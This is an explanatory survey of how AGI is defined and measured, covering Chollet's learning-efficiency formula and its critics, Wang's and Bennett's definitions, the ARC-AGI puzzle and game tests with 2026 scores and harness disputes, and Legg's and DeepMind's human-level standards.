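The example assumes that the difficulty is the same for both systems, but in the full formula difficulty depends on the knowledge a system starts with. If B already has 60 percent of the solution, at most about 40 percent can be missing, so its generalization difficulty is at most about 0.4 and its ratio at most 0.33. Built-in knowledge therefore lowers a system's score both by increasing the denominator and by reducing the numerator.

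Oddly, the formula also gives no credit for finding the simplest rule that fits past data if that rule still works on new data. Suppose a student gets a table of exact measurements of falling stones and works out that the distance grows with the square of the time. This is plausibly the shortest rule that fits the table, and it also works for new measurements, so the generalization difficulty is zero and the student gets no credit. Chollet's reason is that such a task doesn't require adaptation, because the simplest behaviour that worked in the past still works. But finding the simplest rule can be extremely hard, and most people would call it a sign of intelligence.

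### Core knowledge

A test does not compare a person and a machine fairly if it requires knowledge that only one of them has. For example, a quiz about European capitals favours anyone who has read an encyclopedia, and a maze favours anyone with a sense of direction. Nobody can remove the knowledge a person is born with, so Chollet suggests giving the machine the same starting knowledge. The test should require only knowledge that people are born with or acquire very early, and its designers should list all of that knowledge.

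For the list, he uses the theory of core knowledge from developmental psychology, which describes four kinds of innate assumption:

- **Objects.** The world contains things that move as connected wholes. They don't vanish or appear from nowhere, and they affect each other only by contact.
- **Agents.** Some objects have goals and pursue them efficiently. If one shape moves away and another keeps following it, people see a chase.
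- **Number.** People can compare, add and subtract small quantities, whether they see them or hear them.
- **Space.** People have a basic grasp of distance, direction, and the difference between inside and outside.

A test based on this list can't use words, pictures of dogs, or even arrows, because people have to learn what these mean. It also can't use chess, since some people have practised it. Chollet leaves reflexes, such as a baby's grasp, off the list because they matter only to someone building an artificial human body. He also leaves off people's innate ways of learning, because those are part of the intelligence he wants to measure.

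If two systems have similar priors and can learn the same tasks, testers can fix a level of skill and measure how much experience each system needs to reach it. The system that needs less on average is more intelligent.

Psychologists haven't settled what people know at birth. Gurevich (2024), in *On a measure of intelligence*, quotes the psychologists Elizabeth Spelke and Katherine Kinzler, who suggest there may be a fifth system for thinking about social partners. Chollet acknowledges that his list of innate knowledge may be wrong.

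A bigger problem is that adults bring to a test both their innate knowledge and decades of experience with diagrams, games and puzzles. This experience could make a test much easier even if the test doesn't require it. Chollet didn't expect practice to improve people's scores on the puzzles he designed, though he said that someone would need to check. Comparing machines with young children would reduce the problem but not remove it, since even a four-year-old has had four years of practice at seeing.

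### Whether anyone can calculate the score

Nobody can calculate Chollet's score exactly because, like universal intelligence, it relies on Kolmogorov complexity. Gurevich adds in a critique that no program can even estimate Kolmogorov complexity to within a fixed margin of error.

Like universal intelligence, the score also has the problem that it depends on the programming language used to measure complexity. Gurevich shows that the effect can be extreme when one complexity is divided by another. Suppose the generalization difficulty is 1/100 in one language. In another language, where both complexities are a million bits greater, it is 1,000,001/1,000,100, or almost exactly 1.

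If the solution is 100 bits long in the first language, the same change would raise the ratios of systems A and B from 4 and 0.67 to about 50,000 and 8,300. A would still be six times as intelligent as B, because both faced the same difficulty. But the generalization difficulty of every task of similar length would be close to 1, so a system would get nearly as much credit for a task that needs hardly any generalization as for one that needs a lot. A less even change of language could also reverse the order of the two systems.

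Gurevich accepts that one could choose a language with as little built into it as possible. He also thinks that the mathematics isn't important to Chollet's approach, because it works as motivation and inspiration. That seems right. The formula fails as a measuring instrument, but researchers can still apply the idea behind it by counting how many examples a system needs, which doesn't require calculating the length of any shortest program. For example, Chollet suggests training a system on one game and then having an independent arbiter test it on new variants that its developers haven't seen. The score would depend on how much practice the system needed to reach a fixed standard on each variant.

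An informal measure depends heavily on which tasks testers choose. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that researchers who follow Chollet may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle instead of general intelligence. His proposal about games would help, especially if testers added tasks that aren't games, such as learning an invented language or an unfamiliar filing system.

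### What a pretrained model already knows

A language model that solves a puzzle after seeing three examples may have read thousands of similar puzzles in training, so it may be a less efficient learner than it seems. It makes little difference whether that training counts as priors or experience, since Chollet's formula adds the two together. The model's efficiency depends on how much of the solution it already had, which nobody knows.

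Chollet admits that measuring a system's prior knowledge in full would generally be impractical, and recommends comparing only systems with similar priors. That advice doesn't help much in comparing language models with people, because the models are trained on far more text than any person has read.

A better reply is that only relevant knowledge counts. Knowing a lot about cooking or history won't help a model solve a puzzle that involves neither. Testers can therefore try to limit a model's relevant priors, rather than measure them, by inventing tasks unlike anything in its training data and keeping those tasks secret. They can't be certain this has worked, because a new puzzle may have the same underlying solution as one in the training data, even if the two look different.

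This uncertainty affects some results more than others. If a model has read most of the internet and still needs more examples than a person does, it is probably the less efficient learner, since the extra knowledge is unlikely to have hurt it. If it needs fewer examples, it may be a better learner, or it may have already known more about the task.

### Slow learners that become very good

Suppose an AI surgeon needs ten million simulated operations to learn its job, and then gets better results than any human surgeon. It would score low on Chollet's measure, but most patients would choose it. Slow learning is also less of a drawback in a machine than in a person, because a hospital can copy the trained software, while every human surgeon has to train from the beginning.

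Chollet accepts that skill is the right thing to measure when people only want a system to do the specified task, but he argues that skill alone doesn't show what the system would do if the task changed. If the surgeon meets a patient whose organs are on the opposite side from usual, its ability to adapt may matter more than its record. The slow learner may be the more useful machine for a hundred years of routine operations, but its record is weak evidence of general intelligence.

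Critics also doubt that efficient learning is what people mean by intelligence. Gurevich likes the idea that it is one manifestation of intelligence, but he doubts that it is the whole of it and wonders whether the definition covers creativity. The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked Gurevich what real-world phenomenon Chollet's model corresponds to. Chollet compares intelligence as he defines it to fluid intelligence, which psychologists distinguish from accumulated knowledge and skill. This partly answers Valiant's question, but Chollet conceded that he hadn't yet shown that a high score on his own test predicts success at anything else.

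Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, objects that children learn better than adults, so Chollet's definition implies that people become less intelligent as they grow up. Adults do learn many things faster than children, such as the rules of a new card game, but they also start with more knowledge, which Chollet's measure would discount. The objection therefore has some force, but not everyone agrees that intelligence increases throughout life. Psychologists generally think that fluid intelligence declines during adulthood while knowledge continues to grow.

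Chen also asks which of two students is more intelligent: one who learns quickly at first but slows down after mastering 90 percent of a subject, or one who starts slowly but is faster from that point on. Chollet's formula avoids the problem by fixing a level of skill in advance. The first student may be ahead if that level is a pass, and the second if it is complete mastery. This answer is coherent, but it makes a claim about who learns more efficiently incomplete without a stated skill level.

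### Examples, computing and energy

A system that learns from few examples may use more of other resources, such as computing time. Suppose one program learns to recognise a disease from 50 X-rays but needs a week on a large cluster of computers, while another needs 50,000 X-rays and an hour on a laptop. Only the first program would work for a disease with 60 known cases, but the second would be far cheaper for a common disease.

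Chollet's formula counts only information, so the first program would get the higher score if the two were otherwise alike. He lists computing, time, energy and risk as other things that a system can use efficiently, and says that researchers could add them to the definition. He also argues that efficient use of information is often a proxy for energy efficiency and safety. This is plausible for animals, since a fox that learns to avoid a trap after one encounter spends less energy and runs less risk than a fox that needs five. It is less plausible for computers, because a program can often learn from fewer examples by doing more calculation on each.

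ARC Prize, the foundation that runs tests based on Chollet's definition, considers money as well as learning. Its *Leaderboard* plots each system's performance against its cost per task and calls the relationship a key measure of efficiency. A system can learn efficiently and still be expensive to run. On the foundation's latest test, according to AGI Society, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, but ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of one evaluation at $26,000. Anyone who claims that a machine learns more efficiently than a person therefore needs to specify whether it uses fewer examples, fewer actions, less money or less energy.

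### Wang's adaptation under pressure

Some related definitions include limits on time and computing. Wang's *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources". Knowledge is insufficient when the system doesn't already have a perfect procedure for the problem, and resources are insufficient when it has a procedure but lacks the time or computing power to use it.

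Wang breaks this down into three conditions. The system has to be finite, with limited speed and memory that it must manage for itself. It has to work in real time, where new tasks can arrive at any moment and a correct answer may be worthless if it comes too late. It also has to be open, meaning it accepts any task or information it can take in, even if the task is beyond its present skills or the information contradicts its beliefs.

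A doctor in a busy emergency department meets all three of Wang's conditions. Deep Blue was finite and played against the clock, but it wasn't open, because nobody could give it any problem except chess. Wang wouldn't call an ordinary sorting program intelligent either, however fast it was, because it follows a fixed procedure and never changes. For Wang, the opposite of intelligence is a constant ability, such as an animal's instinct. Instincts can work better than intelligence where conditions hardly change.

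Like Chollet, Wang separates intelligence from skill and holds that developers can train a machine to do well on an IQ test without enabling it to learn anything else. But Wang judges adaptation by the attempt rather than the result. Suppose a farmer notices that the last five springs were wet, plants a crop that needs a lot of water, and loses it to a freak drought. The farmer still adapted sensibly, because the decision made good use of the evidence available. Chollet's formula does not count attempts that fall short of the required skill.

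Wang is right that bad luck doesn't make a decision unintelligent. But if a system keeps trying and failing to adapt to ordinary conditions, its failures are surely evidence against its intelligence. *Defining Artificial Intelligence*, a published reply to Wang, suggests giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in the definition, which would better fit how people talk about intelligent animals and human experts. Wang comes closer to this in *A General Theory of Intelligence*, which describes intelligence as a system's ability to achieve its goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

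Wang's definition is hard for language models to meet because he expects an intelligent system to keep updating its beliefs from new experience throughout its life. A model can use what someone told it earlier in a conversation, which is a form of adaptation. But if its connections no longer change and it keeps no notes, it will retain nothing from that conversation in the next one.

### Bennett's artificial scientist

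Bennett (2025), in *What the F\*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, builds on Wang's definition and argues that a system must adapt at least as generally as a human scientist to count as AGI. An artificial scientist would have to decide which questions matter, plan and carry out useful experiments, learn what causes what, and balance gathering knowledge against using what it already had. Bennett concludes that it would need motives and autonomy. Chollet's definition doesn't require a system to choose its own goals, so a machine that learned very well but only when told to could score highly on his measure without being an artificial scientist.

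Bennett also objects to measuring the intelligence of software on its own, because a program's success depends on the hardware that runs it and on its environment. The same program might control one robot well and fail with another whose camera is slow. Bennett therefore assesses the software, hardware and environment together, and counts the examples and the energy that the whole system needs to adapt.

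Bennett groups Chollet with Legg and Hutter as equating simplicity with generality. This is unfair to Chollet, whose concept of generalization difficulty measures how far the simplest rule falls short. The two agree more than Bennett suggests. Bennett recommends choosing the least restrictive hypothesis that meets the requirements, even if it isn't the simplest. In experiments with binary arithmetic, this improved the rate of generalization by 110 to 500 percent over choosing the simplest one.

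Bennett ranks one system as more adaptable than another if it can complete every task the other can, and more. This avoids deciding how much each task is worth, but it leaves most pairs of systems unranked. For example, a language model can summarise a thousand legal documents in an afternoon, which no scientist can do, but it can't smell something burning in the laboratory, as a scientist can. Neither can do everything the other can, so neither ranks as more adaptable. To say whether the model adapts "at least as generally" as the scientist, someone would have to decide how much each ability should count.

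## The ARC-AGI tests of learning

In 2019 Chollet published a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now known as ARC-AGI-1, along with his definition of intelligence. The puzzles were a first attempt to measure efficient learning in practice. Two more tests followed, in 2025 and 2026. Each test measures whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules from very little experience, using only the core knowledge that people have from early childhood. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that Chollet and Mike Knoop started in 2024, runs all three tests and holds a yearly contest.

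### A grid puzzle

Each puzzle in the first two tests has a few examples, typically three, and a test grid. Each example is a pair of coloured grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second. The solver has to find the rule and apply it to the test grid. Here is an invented puzzle, easier than most real ones, in which B is a blue square, Y is a yellow square and a dot is a black square.

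```
Example 1                Example 2              Test
before      after        before     after       before
B B B B .   B B B B .    B B B .    B B B .     B B B . B B B
B . . B .   B Y Y B .    B . . .    B . . .     B . B . B . B
B B B B .   B B B B .    B B B .    B B B .     B . B . B . B
. . . . .   . . . . .    . . . .    . . . .     B B B . B . B

. . . . . . .
```

In the first example, the black squares inside the blue shape turn yellow. In the second, nothing changes, because the shape has a gap on the right. So the rule is to fill in any area that blue squares completely enclose. In the test grid, the two black squares inside the left-hand shape turn yellow, and the right-hand shape stays as it is because it is open at the bottom.

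Real puzzles use grids of up to 30 by 30 squares and ten colours, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues explain in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The solver gets two attempts. Every puzzle has a different rule, so remembering the answer to one doesn't reveal the answer to another. People see the grids as pictures, but a language model usually gets them as rows of numbers, with each number standing for a colour.

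Developers can practise on the public puzzles, but the official scores come from hidden ones. ARC-AGI-2 has two hidden sets of 120 puzzles each. The ARC Prize Foundation uses the "semi-private" set to test commercial models, which means sending the puzzles to the companies' computers. The companies must agree not to keep the puzzles, but the foundation acknowledges that some may leak over time. It uses the fully private set for the contest, where programs run without internet access.

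The foundation also tests people. Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1, scored 97 and 98 percent, and solved every puzzle between them. For ARC-AGI-2, the foundation recruited more than 400 members of the public, had between two and ten people try each puzzle, and kept only puzzles that at least two had solved. Its claim that humans can solve 100 percent of the puzzles means that at least two people in this group solved each one, though as many as eight others may have failed it.

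### ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI systems for about five years. The winner of the first contest, in 2020, scored about 20 percent with a program that tried huge numbers of combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. Language models did worse. GPT-3 scored 0 percent in 2020, and GPT-4o, a far more capable model, scored only 5 percent in 2024. This supported Chollet's view that more training data can increase a system's skill without improving its ability to learn.

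Two methods changed this in 2024. The first was test-time training, in which a program trains its neural network further on a puzzle's examples before answering, and it raised the best contest score to 53.5 percent. The second was reasoning, in which a language model writes out a long chain of working before it answers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* announced in December 2024 that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 had scored 75.7 percent within a spending limit of $10,000, and 87.5 percent with 172 times as much computing. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public puzzles, which the rules allowed, but its scores were still far above GPT-4o's 5 percent.

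ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the same format but required more steps of reasoning, such as applying several rules in sequence or working out what a shape stands for. People take about five minutes on average to solve one of its puzzles, compared with 30 seconds for ARC-AGI-1. The winner of the 2025 contest, a team from Nvidia, scored 24 percent at 20 cents a puzzle. By December the best commercial model, Claude Opus 4.5, had reached 37.6 percent at $2.20 a puzzle, according to ARC Prize. The startup Poetiq built software that made a model revise its answers repeatedly, which raised the score of Google's Gemini 3 Pro from 31 to 54 percent and the cost from 81 cents to about $30 a puzzle. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that Poetiq then got 75 percent on public puzzles with GPT-5.2, for under $8 each.

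The foundation had long offered a grand prize for an open-source program that scored 85 percent, and nobody won it in 2024 or 2025. Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026) reports that four teams passed that mark on the private puzzles in the results of December 4, 2026. Yi-Chia Chen, competing as Fields Model, came first with 91.25 percent. EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026) gives the same score.

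A high score from a contest entry is weak evidence of generality, because people build these programs to solve grid puzzles, and some can do almost nothing else. The Tiny Recursive Model scored 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 with only 7 million adjustable numbers, far fewer than a large language model has. CompressARC, which has 76,000 and starts each puzzle without any previous training, solved 20 percent. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a method that uses no neural network and solved 13 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, for a few thousandths of a cent each. After they adapted it, the method also rediscovered some equations from physics and biology, but it can't translate a letter or plan a holiday.

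A general-purpose model's score is better evidence, as long as its developers didn't prepare it for the test in particular.

### Evidence of overfitting

A model is overfitted when it has learned the peculiarities of its training material instead of something that carries over to new cases. Chollet and colleagues believe that models have overfitted to the first two ARC tests, by accident or on purpose. Their evidence comes from the reasoning that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote during a test. The model called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta, which is correct for ARC puzzles, although the foundation had given it only numbers and had never mentioned ARC.

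Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't prevent this kind of overfitting if they closely resemble the public ones. A company can have a model write new puzzles in the same style, solve them, check the answers by computer and train on the reasoning that led to correct answers. After millions of these, few of the hidden puzzles will differ much from ones the model has practised. Chollet described the same method in 2019 for gaining skill at a video game through extensive training, except that here the model learns reasoning instead of storing moves.

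The colour names show that the model knew the format, but Chollet and colleagues admit that they can't measure how much that knowledge helped. A model that knows the format still has to solve the new tasks. A better check is to give models a test in a format they haven't seen, which the foundation did in March 2026.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 consists of simple video games. The player sees a 64 by 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can press up to five keys, undo a move, or click a square. There are no instructions, so the player must work out what the controls do and what counts as winning. In one game, the player must turn a container the right way and dip it in paint to copy a pattern. Another is a maze with guards and moving patrols. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Nothing moves until the player acts, so fast reflexes don't help.

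*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, describes the design. To check that two games were different enough, the designers tried to write one program that solved both. If it was less than half the combined length of two separate solutions, the games were probably too similar. The designers also tested levels by having a computer press keys at random, and aimed for it to win no more than once in 10,000 tries, except on some easy opening levels.

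There are 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. The public games are only a demonstration, and the designers deliberately made the hidden games unlike them, whereas the public puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 were practice for the hidden ones.

The foundation tested the games on 486 members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. It paid them at least $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they completed. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level on their first attempt.

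### Scoring by actions

Instead of just counting wins, the foundation compares the number of actions an AI needs with the number people need. Every key press or click in the game counts as an action, but thinking doesn't. The score for a level is

S = min(1.15, h / a)<sup>2</sup>

where:

- a is the number of actions the AI took to complete the level.
- h is the human baseline, which is the median number of actions among the people who completed the level. If two people are tied for the middle place, the foundation uses the slower one.
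- min means that h / a counts as 1.15 if it is any higher, so that an AI gains little from finding a freak shortcut.

Take a level with a human baseline of 10 actions.

- An AI that takes 10 actions scores 1<sup>2</sup>, or 100 percent.
- An AI that takes 20 scores 0.5<sup>2</sup>, or 25 percent.
- An AI that takes 50 scores 0.2<sup>2</sup>, or 4 percent.
- An AI that takes 8 has a ratio of 1.25, which the cap reduces to 1.15. Squaring that gives 132 percent, although the technical report says elsewhere that a level can score at most 115 percent.

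The report gives the example of an AI that takes 100 actions and scores 1 percent. This couldn't happen on the official leaderboard, because the foundation saves money by stopping an AI at five times the human number of actions.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights rise from 1 for the first level to 5 for the fifth. If an AI matches the baseline on the first three, takes twice as many actions on the fourth and never finishes the fifth, it scores (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or 47 percent. Being fast on the early levels can't make up for missing the last one, because the score for a game can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, which here is 10/15. Many games have more than five levels. The 25 public ones have 183 in total, according to *Schema* (2026).

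Squaring makes the scores look low. An AI that won every game but always took twice as many actions as the baseline would score only 25 percent. Most people wouldn't get close to 100 percent either. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI used the foundation's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48 percent on the public games.

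### The scores in 2026

A model can play only through a harness, the software that shows it each new grid, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. The table gives scores in the foundation's standard harness and, where they exist, in a second harness that uses the memory features provided by the model's developer. The models are listed roughly in the order they were tested.

| Model | Standard harness | Company's memory features |
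|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43% | |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score when the test came out in March. GPT-6 Astra's results followed in early September, less than six months later. The last three rows show the newest scores, which Faisal reported in December.

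ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviewed 160 recordings of early failures. Often a model identified what a key did but not how to use it. In the painting game, Claude Opus 4.7 worked out within six moves how to turn the container and how to dip it, but never combined the two actions. Models also mistook the games for familiar ones. GPT-5.5 misidentified a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. Sometimes a model won a level without understanding why. Opus 4.7 completed the first level of one game after wrongly inferring that clicking teleported its character, and it kept that theory in the second level, where it needed to push things.

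In GPT-6 Astra's recordings, by contrast, ARC Prize found that the model had invented a compact notation for each game. The model noted, for example, that on turn 5 it was at a certain position, carrying nothing and facing west. It also wrote down the rules it had discovered and the exact order of its planned moves.

The contest for ARC-AGI-3 has harder conditions than the leaderboard, since entries must run offline on limited hardware. Tufa Labs won with 72.56 percent, and the $700,000 grand prize remains unclaimed. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 percent on the contest's public leaderboard, not the final private one. The system is built on a freely available Chinese language model. It tries a few moves at a time to test a guess about the rules, and keeps files of the rules it has confirmed and those it has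 ruled out. It was not trained on the test games, but its designers clearly knew what kind of test it would face.

### The dispute over the harness

The foundation originally gave every model the same short prompt and no tools, because people can put their own intelligence into a harness. To demonstrate this, it released a program that scores 100 percent on the public games by replaying recorded human moves, a small version of Block's lookup table. Researchers at Duke University built a less extreme example, a harness they developed while working with a few of the games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97 percent on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0 with or without it.

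In July 2026, OpenAI argued that the official harness made its models look much worse than they were. The harness discarded a model's private reasoning after each move, so GPT-5.6 Sol could see only its past moves and some brief notes, and had to work out the game again every turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves.

OpenAI turned on two settings that it uses in its own products. One keeps Sol's private reasoning from turn to turn. The other, compaction, replaces old material with a summary instead of deleting it. With both on, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 percent, and Sol wrote a sixth as much text. Sol's official score of 7.8 percent isn't comparable with either figure, because it comes from the semi-private games.

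Chollet largely accepted the argument. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but would accept general settings that the company didn't develop for ARC-AGI-3 and offers to all its customers. He conceded that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons less fair, but thought this tolerable if the foundation reported the settings and the cost.

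The foundation now reports two results. In the standard harness, a model keeps only the notes it chooses to write. With what the foundation calls the Provider Adapter, a model also keeps its private reasoning and can summarise long conversations. For GPT-6 Astra, memory mattered far more than thinking time. The model scored at least 96.7 percent with the adapter at every reasoning setting, including none, but between 17.5 and 62.7 percent in the standard harness.

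OpenAI was right about the main point, because letting a player keep its earlier thoughts gives it no information about the games, and people in the trials could remember what they had been thinking a moment before. The early scores therefore understated what at least OpenAI's models could do, and the harness may have partly caused some of the mistakes in the recordings of GPT-5.5. Still, ARC Prize has a reasonable case for keeping the standard version, since it supplies all the information a player needs to win, and the foundation thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes.

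Both results are scores for a system, meaning a model together with some software. The standard harness lets researchers compare models under the same conditions, though those conditions may suit one company's model better than another's. The adapter gives a better idea of what customers can get. A claim of AGI is normally about what a machine can do in use, so the adapter result is more relevant, as long as whoever makes the claim says that the result depends on the memory features.

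Chollet's distinction between general and custom software won't always be easy to apply. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and colleagues won the contest's prize for best paper with a harness that keeps a complete record of the game and lets the model search it with code. This feature could help with many long tasks besides games. It would break Chollet's rule if its designers built it for ARC-AGI-3, but not if a company sold the same feature to everyone. The technical report predicts that the best ideas will become features sold to everyone, as reasoning did after starting as an outside technique for prompting GPT-3.

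### How much GPT-6 Astra's result proves

With the adapter and at the highest reasoning setting, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 percent of levels, and 51.7 percent fewer on average. The foundation found that once a leading model understands a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after machines could win the games.

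The comparison probably favors the model a little. The people had 90 minutes and earned $5 for each game they completed, so it made sense for them to press keys quickly and see what happened. The model could think longer between moves without losing points. But the baseline leaves out everyone who failed to complete a level, so the model was compared with the more successful players. Hurried play alone is unlikely to explain a lead this large.

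The more serious doubt is that Astra, like any pretrained model, may have practised on similar games in training. To guard against this, ARC Prize relies partly on a rule that commercial models on its leaderboard must come from companies with more than $10 million in monthly revenue, because such companies need their models to be useful for other things. This is a fairly weak safeguard, since all four of the leading American labs advertised their ARC scores in 2025 and so also have a reason to train for the test.

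A leak is also possible, though there is no direct evidence of one. The foundation looks for leaks by comparing scores on the public and semi-private games, but it has given conflicting accounts of which are harder. The technical report calls the hidden games "significantly more difficult", and GPT-5.6 Sol did score lower on them. The current testing policy says the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. The foundation may have learned more about the games as it tested more models. But a leak would also make the hidden games start to look easier than the public ones, so this check can't rule one out.

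Astra learned with fewer actions than the people in the trials but at far greater expense. The 99.9 percent run cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games, and Astra's run in the standard harness cost $26,098. The foundation paid people about $13 for each game they attempted, before bonuses. It estimates that the electricity to run a human brain for one game would cost less than a tenth of a cent, though a company's price for using a model covers much more than electricity.

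The games are also unlike most of life. They are deterministic, so the same action in the same situation always has the same result. They have fixed rules and a definite way to win, and a player can restart a level after a mistake. Someone starting a new job has to deal with colleagues who change their minds, conflicting instructions and mistakes that nobody can undo. Astra's result is strong evidence that it can work out the rules of a small, orderly world it hasn't seen before, which is part of learning, but the result doesn't show that Astra could learn any job a person can.

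### What the foundation says its tests prove

The foundation's public statements have sometimes suggested that its tests would show when AGI had arrived. Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives* interpreted the launch of ARC-AGI-3 this way. In The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*, the foundation says of the gap between people and machines, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI." This implies that a machine that fails the test is not AGI, but not that a machine that passes is.

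ARC Prize says it made clear at the launch that saturating the test would not be "proof of achieving AGI". In September it called GPT-6 Astra's results a major milestone and meaningful progress, but said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI.

This fits the foundation's longer-standing criterion that AGI will have arrived when nobody can find tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI (ARC Prize, 2025). One saturated test shows that one group of such tasks has gone. The criterion is demanding because a single remaining task can refute a claim of AGI, and no finite number of tests can prove that none remain. It also depends on which tasks count. If physical tasks do, making coffee in a stranger's kitchen is an obvious candidate for one that is easy for people and hard for AI.

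The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. According to Faisal, its organisers think that AI can now work through open problems exhaustively once somebody has stated them formally, and they cite the new proofs about the Navier–Stokes equations and the Riemann hypothesis. They will test for what they call the "invention gap" with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones.

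This may be hard to reconcile with the principle behind the first three tests, that ordinary people could do them. Some invention is ordinary, such as making up a game to keep a bored child happy. If the tasks are like that, failing them would be good evidence that a machine lacks something nearly everyone has. Failure would be weak evidence of that if the tasks are closer to scientific discovery, as it would be on Hassabis's test about general relativity.

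## Human abilities and levels as the standard

People use "human-level" both for a machine that can do what nearly every adult can do and for one that can do what only Einstein did. Anyone who defines AGI by comparing machines with people therefore has to specify which people. The usual choices are a typical adult, a well-educated adult, someone trained in the task, and the best expert alive.

Suppose a model drafts contracts better than 99 percent of adults, most of whom have never drafted one, but better than only 40 percent of the lawyers who draft them for a living. The model is human-level by the standard of the typical adult, and probably by that of the well-educated adult, but it falls slightly short of the median specialist and far short of the best. The choice of standard matters less for tasks that everyone practises, such as following a conversation, because the best people are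 not so far ahead of the rest.

Using trained specialists as the standard also means comparing the system with a different person for each task. A system that translated as well as the median translator, read X-rays as well as the median radiologist and kept accounts as well as the median accountant would have a wider range of expertise than any human has had. A definition of general intelligence that required this range would therefore exclude all humans.

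### Minimal AGI and full AGI

Shane Legg, who suggested the name AGI, now uses two of these standards to define two thresholds. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* summarises an interview in which he describes minimal AGI as an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as developing a new scientific theory or composing a symphony. Legg gave minimal AGI a 50 percent chance by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years later. By November 2026 his provisional estimate for minimal AGI was 65 percent, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*.

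Legg also proposes a two-stage test. A system first has to pass a large set of typical human cognitive tasks. Teams of people with access to every detail of the system then spend months looking for weak points, and it qualifies if they find none. Developers would struggle to prepare for the second stage, because they can't train a system on tasks the teams haven't thought of. But months of searching would also find weak points in any person, since people misjudge optical illusions, forget names, and get simple probability problems wrong. A fair version of the test would count only failures on tasks that most people can do.

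Demis Hassabis, who runs the company Legg helped to found, sets a higher standard. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he takes AGI to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. He proposes an "Einstein Test" for it, in which a machine must discover general relativity from what people knew in 1911. A machine could fail this test, as almost all people would, and still be a minimal AGI.

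### Google DeepMind's levels

A definition can grade systems against several human standards instead of one. *Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote, rates systems on two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it performs at that level. A narrow system handles a clearly defined task or set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The examples in the table come from the paper and date from 2023.

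| Level | Performance | Narrow examples | General examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. No AI | | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do the tasks |
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Alexa | None yet |
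| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | None yet |
| 4. Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | None yet |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, Stockfish | None yet |

From level 2 up, the percentiles refer only to adults who have the skill in question. To be Competent at writing English, for example, a system has to match the median adult who is literate and fluent in English.

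Morris and colleagues judged that the best chatbots of September 2023 were Competent at short essays and simple programming but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics and getting facts right. They classified the chatbots as Emerging AGI because a system's overall level depends on its performance on most tasks. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, report that systems of about 2024 still reached only that level on the same scheme. Neither classification is a good guide to current models, since models have since solved famous open problems in mathematics.

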